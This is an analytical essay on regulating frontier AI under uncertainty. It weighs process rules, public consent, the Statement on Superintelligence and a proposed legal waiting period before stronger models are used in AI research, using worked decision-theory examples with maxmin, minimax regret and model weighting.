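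Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with AI, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. A ban on a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is process regulation. They accept that limited understanding can justify postponing substantive rules. But they argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules, because requiring developers to register models, assess risks and report incidents would produce the missing evidence.

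Process rules are therefore a direct response to probability ambiguity. They also impose a comparatively small burden, so they come closer than a ban to meeting Gardiner's condition on gains. Some developers may fear that the information these rules produce will lead to stricter ones. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the evidence persuaded policymakers. The two camps agree more than their slogans suggest. Bommasani and colleagues also call for a registry and incident reporting, though they do not specify what regulators should do.

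Waiting for evidence can be a form of precaution, depending on what happens in the meantime. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that a reversible option has extra value if the decision-maker expects to learn more later. Suppose a regulator cannot undo the release of an AI system that would bring a benefit of 1 and might cause a loss of 20. She thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the probability of the loss is 0.01 and a 10 per cent chance that it is 0.20. Approving now has an expected value of 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.42. If a study would reveal the right probability, she could wait and approve only if it is 0.01, which is worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. She should therefore wait unless the study and the delay would reduce that value by more than 0.30, even if she has no aversion to risk or ambiguity.

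If an AI system is already in use and spreading fast, regulators who wait until they understand it may no longer be able to contain it. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, compare AI to a pandemic, where border closures work best early, before officials have complete information. How much evidence to demand before acting therefore depends partly on whether acting too late is worse than acting unnecessarily, and people who accept the same data can disagree about that.

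### Holding back until the public has decided

A different argument for restraint is that the public has not agreed to the risk. In Hardin's press release, Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, complains that nobody developing these systems has asked humanity "if this is OK". On this view, companies should not expose everyone to a danger without permission, even if they expect the benefits to outweigh it.

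This argument could hold even if everyone knew the odds. A surgeon who knows that an operation kills one patient in a thousand still needs the patient's consent, however worthwhile the operation. People can also consent when the odds are unknown, as volunteers do in early drug trials, provided they understand that nobody knows the odds. Probabilities still matter, because few people would insist on a public decision about a danger known to be negligible.

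The comparison with surgery is limited because a decision about superintelligence affects everyone, while a patient decides only for herself. If each person had a veto, superintelligence could never be approved, so a vote or some other collective decision has to replace individual consent. People with diseases that AI might cure have not consented to a ban either.

As described earlier, Narayanan and Kapoor also appeal to legitimacy, but they argue that the state must justify restricting developers. Tokson objects that their standard would invalidate a large share of existing law. The two appeals to legitimacy conflict over who needs permission, those who impose a risk or those who restrict an activity, and no estimate of the probability of disaster can resolve that conflict.

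### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on developing superintelligence that would last until scientists broadly agree that developers will do it "safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in". Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported its launch on 22 October 2025, and by July 2026 the Statement had 71,390 signatures. A signatory writing in Asia Times stressed that it asks for a ban, unlike the 2023 call for a temporary pause.

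The demand for scientific consensus mainly addresses probability ambiguity. Researchers might meet it by learning how such systems behave and how to control them, but a vote could not. The demand for public buy-in addresses governance ambiguity, since people may disagree about whether they want superintelligence even if they agree about its dangers.

| | Strong public buy-in | No strong public buy-in |
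|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus on safety | both demands met | deliberation or a vote |
| No scientific consensus on safety | safety research | safety research, and deliberation or a vote |

The demand for consensus also contains a value judgement. If scientists agreed that the chance of losing control was one in 10,000, that would resolve the ambiguity about probability, but people could still disagree about whether that chance is safe. The word "controllably" doesn't specify who should be in control. Engineers might consider a system controllable if it always obeyed the company that built it, while other people might fear that obedience.

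Public buy-in may in turn depend on safety. Some people would support development once scientists agreed that it was safe, but others would not. A paragraph introducing the Statement mentions economic obsolescence and losses of freedom and dignity as well as extinction, and some of these could result from a system that worked as its makers intended. A pollster could find out which concern matters more by asking people whether they would support superintelligence if scientists agreed that humans could control it.

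The poll that the institute released with the Statement leaves this unclear. Hardin reports that 64 per cent of Americans wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, and that 5 per cent supported the status quo of unregulated development. The first figure does not show how many of the 64 per cent would want superintelligence after scientists agreed. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that 95 per cent of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. However, people who did not support the status quo may have been undecided, or may have wanted the race regulated rather than ended.

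Even signatories differ over what they are asking for. The computer scientist Stuart Russell describes the Statement as "simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures", which leaves out public buy-in. On that description, scientists could satisfy the signatories by showing that superintelligence was safe. Under the Statement's wording, the ban would remain until both scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe and the public supported it.

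## A worked case: delaying the use of a stronger AI model in AI research

Slowing the use of AI in building superintelligence is a much milder measure than banning superintelligence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026) proposed a legal waiting period for this purpose, which would bind his own company, Anthropic. He is worried about full recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds a better successor without people taking part or understanding what is happening. He thinks AI cannot do this yet but may be able to soon.

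Under the proposal, companies could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future models until a waiting period ended. The period would be "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", and a government agency could lengthen it substantially (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). Anthropic has meanwhile adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, during which its safety and security staff can still use the new model.

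AI already speeds up this kind of research a good deal. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the evaluation group METR found Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. Waiting also hurts a company's competitive position. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei calling a separate six-week delay "very substantial", because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

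### Objections to the wording

Twelve days before the essay appeared, Leicht complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026) that nobody knew what "pacing" AI would mean in practice. It could mean giving AI research less computing power, stopping development until a model meets a safety standard, or limiting how much progress is allowed at a time. People who support "pacing" may therefore support different policies.

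A waiting period is more specific, but a law would still have to define it. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, lists what the drafters must settle: how long the wait lasts, what it blocks, when it starts and which models it covers. In annawang's version, the wait starts when the developer files a digital fingerprint of the model with an auditor.

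Most of this is what Johansen and Rausand call linguistic ambiguity, and careful drafting can remove it. The exception is the word "significantly". Testers can measure how much more capable a new model is, but the size of the improvement that should trigger the wait depends partly on how much risk legislators will accept.

### Objections about the odds

Other critics doubt the wait would achieve much. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, supports a waiting period but wants a longer one. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait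 by 37. The effect is limited because research would continue with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker.

Both estimates come from the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, so they do not confirm each other. They also measure a delay, whereas the decision depends on how much the wait lowers the probability of catastrophe. Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and four months is well short of that. Four months could still be valuable if safety researchers can use the time to fix a serious flaw. How much they could do in that time is a hard factual question.

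The critics also disagree about the danger itself. Amodei thinks that the right choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. Lifland expects that making the risk very small would take many years, and therefore wants a pause and an agreement with China. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, seems less worried. He told CBS News in September, "I think this is becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). These disagreements are examples of probability ambiguity, although each critic may also have views about how much risk is tolerable.

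Another worry is that a rival will not wait. Amodei (2026) warned in the September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that not building AI could leave it to authoritarian powers. That was an argument against stopping, but opponents of a waiting period can use a weaker version of it. According to Parekh, Amodei puts the American lead over China at rarely more than six to twelve months, and repeated waits could use up part of that lead.

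### Objections about duty and authority

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, criticises Anthropic because it will not adopt the longer wait unless its competitors do too. Häggström argues that anyone on track to destroy the world has a duty to delay or preferably prevent it, whatever others do. Someone could accept every forecast, including the probability that Anthropic is on such a track, and still reject the moral claim that competitors' behaviour is no excuse.

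Häggström also compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing down is not enough and the driver has to stop. The fog represents unknown odds well. But a driver loses almost nothing by stopping, so the comparison assumes that the benefits of AI are small enough to give up or postpone. Amodei disputes this assumption as well as the odds.

Sacks calls the plan "regulatory capture". *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports his argument that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of the rules while startups cannot. Whether startups would bear those costs is a factual question, and a law that covered only frontier companies would spare most startups. How much market power to accept in return for safety is a question of values.

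Sacks had also objected to Amodei's September essay over who should decide. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks told the companies to slow down by themselves if they wanted to, and to stop asking for an exemption from competition law or a system of government approval. Sacks thinks product liability already disciplines them. Amodei, quoted by Mowshowitz, answers that companies should face both regulation and liability. Better forecasts might show how well liability deters dangerous development, but they could not establish whether companies, courts or legislators should set the pace.

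### Two models of the risk

The numbers from here on are illustrative, and nobody has estimated them for the actual proposal. Suppose a legislator must decide whether to require a 60-day wait. Waiting causes a loss of 1, which covers everything that people lose by getting better AI later. A catastrophe, defined as AI systems permanently escaping human control by 2035, causes a loss of *L*.

Two models of the risk seem credible. Waiting cuts the probability of catastrophe from 0.01 to 0.009 on the pessimistic model and from 0.0001 to 0.00009 on the optimistic one. Waiting is worthwhile if the reduction multiplied by *L* is more than 1, so *L* must be above 1,000 on the pessimistic model and above 100,000 on the optimistic one.

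| | *L* = 500 | *L* = 1,500 | *L* = 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic model: waiting | −5.5 | −14.5 | −1,801 |
| Pessimistic model: not waiting | −5 | −15 | −2,000 |
| Optimistic model: waiting | −1.045 | −1.135 | −19 |
| Optimistic model: not waiting | −0.05 | −0.15 | −20 |

Under both models, a relaxed party who puts *L* at 500 does better by not waiting, while a worried party who puts it at 200,000 does better by waiting. Research that showed which model is right would therefore not change either party's choice, even though the models differ by a factor of a hundred. Provided the parties have the same catastrophe and the same costs in mind, their dispute is over values.

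That should be checked against the earlier example of a ten-year ban, in which eight billion lives were at stake and the treatments would save a million lives a year. If waiting postponed the treatments by 126 days, it would lead to about 345,000 deaths, and *L* would be about 23,000. Someone who still puts *L* at 500 must think that waiting does as much harm as 16 million deaths or be imagining a milder catastrophe. Someone who counts future generations could easily put *L* above 100,000.

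The result also depends on how much the wait reduces the risk. If it cut each probability by a twentieth instead of a tenth, both thresholds would double, and the worried party would be indifferent on the optimistic model. Research into the effect of waiting could therefore matter to someone whose choice would not change with research into the overall danger.

### When the models disagree

For a middle party who puts *L* at 1,500, waiting is better under the pessimistic model and worse under the optimistic one. The choice also depends on the decision rule. Maxmin expected utility favours waiting, because the worst value is −14.5 for waiting and −15 for not waiting. Minimax regret favours not waiting, because the largest regret is 0.5 for not waiting (if the pessimistic model is right) and 0.985 for waiting (if the optimistic model is right). Giving the models equal weight also favours not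 waiting, with an average value of −7.58, compared with −7.82 for waiting.

Waiting is the better choice on average if the pessimistic model is more than about 66 per cent likely, so evidence about how to weight the models can help the party decide. If the evidence doesn't support any weights, the choice between maxmin and minimax regret depends on the party's attitude to unknown odds.

The middle party also has a reason to fund research into which model is right. If the two models are equally likely, learning this before deciding would raise the party's expected value from −7.58 to −7.33, so the research is worth up to about a quarter of the value lost by waiting. It is worth nothing to the other two parties.

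### A third model, in which a rival takes the lead

Suppose an opponent of the proposal adds a third model in which a less careful rival is close behind, so the probability of catastrophe is already 0.02. Waiting lets the rival take the lead and raises the probability to 0.0205.

Not waiting is better for every party on this model. For the relaxed party, not waiting has a value of −10, against −11.25 for waiting. The values are −30 against −31.75 for the middle party, and −4,000 against −4,101 for the worried one. These are also each option's worst values, so under maxmin every party would now choose not to wait.

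| Rule | *L* = 500 | *L* = 1,500 | *L* = 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maxmin, two models | do not wait | wait | wait |
| Maxmin, three models | do not wait | do not wait | do not wait |
| Minimax regret, two or three models | do not wait | do not wait | wait |
| Equal weights, two or three models | do not wait | do not wait | wait |

The reversal is hard to defend in the worried party's case. Waiting gains her 199 if the pessimistic model is right and loses her 101 if the rival model is. If those were the only possibilities, waiting would be a bad bet only if she were more than 66 per cent sure of the rival model.

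The maxmin choice here depends much more on the 0.02 than on the harm that waiting does. If waiting raised the probability from 0.005 to 0.0055 instead, the harm would be the same, but the rival model would no longer give the worst values and each party would return to its earlier choice. But a model in which the probability was 0.02 with or without a wait would be enough to make maxmin reject waiting for every party, since each would lose 1 by waiting and gain nothing.

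Supporters of the proposal can also change the result by adding a model. If they add a fourth model in which waiting cuts the probability from 0.05 to 0.045, maxmin recommends waiting to all three parties. Even the relaxed party now compares −23.5 for waiting with −25 for not waiting. Whoever decides which models are credible can therefore decide the result, without changing anyone's values or showing that any model is likely.

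### Is the choice of models about evidence or framing?

Much of the rival model concerns facts. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the United States has room to slow down because it has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China, a more durable advantage than a research lead of a few months. Slowing down would also give American companies time to protect their models from theft. Parrack's main example is a cap on the computing power used for research. A waiting period instead limits which models do the research, so extra computing power may compensate for it less well.

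A domestic slowdown could also slow China down. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) points out that Chinese companies would have weaker American models to steal or to distil (use a model's answers to train their own). If Chinese progress depends heavily on such copying, an American delay might not let China overtake. Researchers could investigate how heavily it depends on copying.

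Other parts of the model depend on framing. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks which capabilities a country must lead in, by how much and for how long, to count as leading in AI. A country might have the strongest model for a month and still lack the factories and energy to use it widely. Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but considers the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated".

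The definition of catastrophe also matters. Someone who fears an authoritarian government with the best AI may be afraid of domination by people, which is a different outcome from AI escaping human control. Adding the probability of domination to the 0.0205 would treat the two outcomes as equally bad without any argument that they are. It would be better to list domination separately, so that the parties can say how likely and how bad they think it is.

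To tell whether a dispute over including a model is about evidence or framing, an analyst can ask each side what observation would change their minds. An opponent of the delay who answers "proof that China could not catch up within a year" is treating the rival model as a question of evidence. If no observation would change their minds, the disagreement is probably about framing, and the analyst should not settle it quietly by choosing which models to include. The analyst can show the result with and without the disputed model and leave the choice to whoever is accountable for the decision.

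### The order of work

The legislator must first specify the options and the outcomes. "Wait or do not wait" leaves out some serious alternatives. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) consider a cap on computing power for AI research about as good as delaying the use of new models, or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two. VandeHei and Allen report that OpenAI's leaders proposed shared limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people. The legislator must assign each alternative its own cost and its own effect on the probability of catastrophe.

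She can then find out whose verdict depends on the probabilities. The relaxed party rejects waiting under all three models. The middle party needs to know whether the pessimistic model is right. The worried party had no use for research into the models before the rival model appeared, but now needs to know whether a rival would take the lead.

Research should start with the questions whose answers could change a verdict. If the three models are equally likely, learning which is right would be worth about 34 times the loss from waiting to the worried party, about a sixth of that loss to the middle party, and nothing to the relaxed one. Almost all of the value comes from the question about the rival. A general study of whether AI is dangerous would be easier to justify to the public but less useful here.

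Someone must still decide what to do while the research is under way. A government can repeal a waiting period, though a lost lead may be hard to regain. Meanwhile, Anthropic's 14-day experiment could show how much a short wait slows the company's research and what its safety staff find in that time, but it cannot show how foreign rivals would respond to a law that bound every American company.

Even if the research rules out the rival model, the relaxed and worried parties will still disagree, and further forecasts will not help them. They can look for a measure that sacrifices less. If the pessimistic model is right, for example, the relaxed party would accept any measure that cuts the probability by 0.001 and sacrifices less than 0.5. If they find none, the remaining choice belongs to a legislature or another body that answers to the people at risk. That body should also consider Häggström's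 objection, because a duty that holds whatever the consequences cannot be expressed as a value of *L*.

### A checklist for judging someone else's argument

1. What exactly is the proposed measure, and what is the alternative? A claim about "pacing" may be true of a cap on computing power and false of a 60-day wait.
2. Which outcome does the speaker fear, and by when? Two people who both say "catastrophe" may mean the loss of human control and the victory of a foreign government.
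3. Does the evidence concern how likely the harm is, or how much the measure would reduce it? A high probability is a poor reason for a measure that would not lower it.
4. Who would still object if everyone accepted the speaker's probabilities? For those people, more research is the wrong remedy.
5. Does the speaker examine the worst case for both acting and not acting?
6. Would the conclusion survive if someone added or removed one credible model? If not, ask what evidence justifies the list.
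7. Who would make the value judgements that remain, and do they answer to the people who would bear the risk and the cost?
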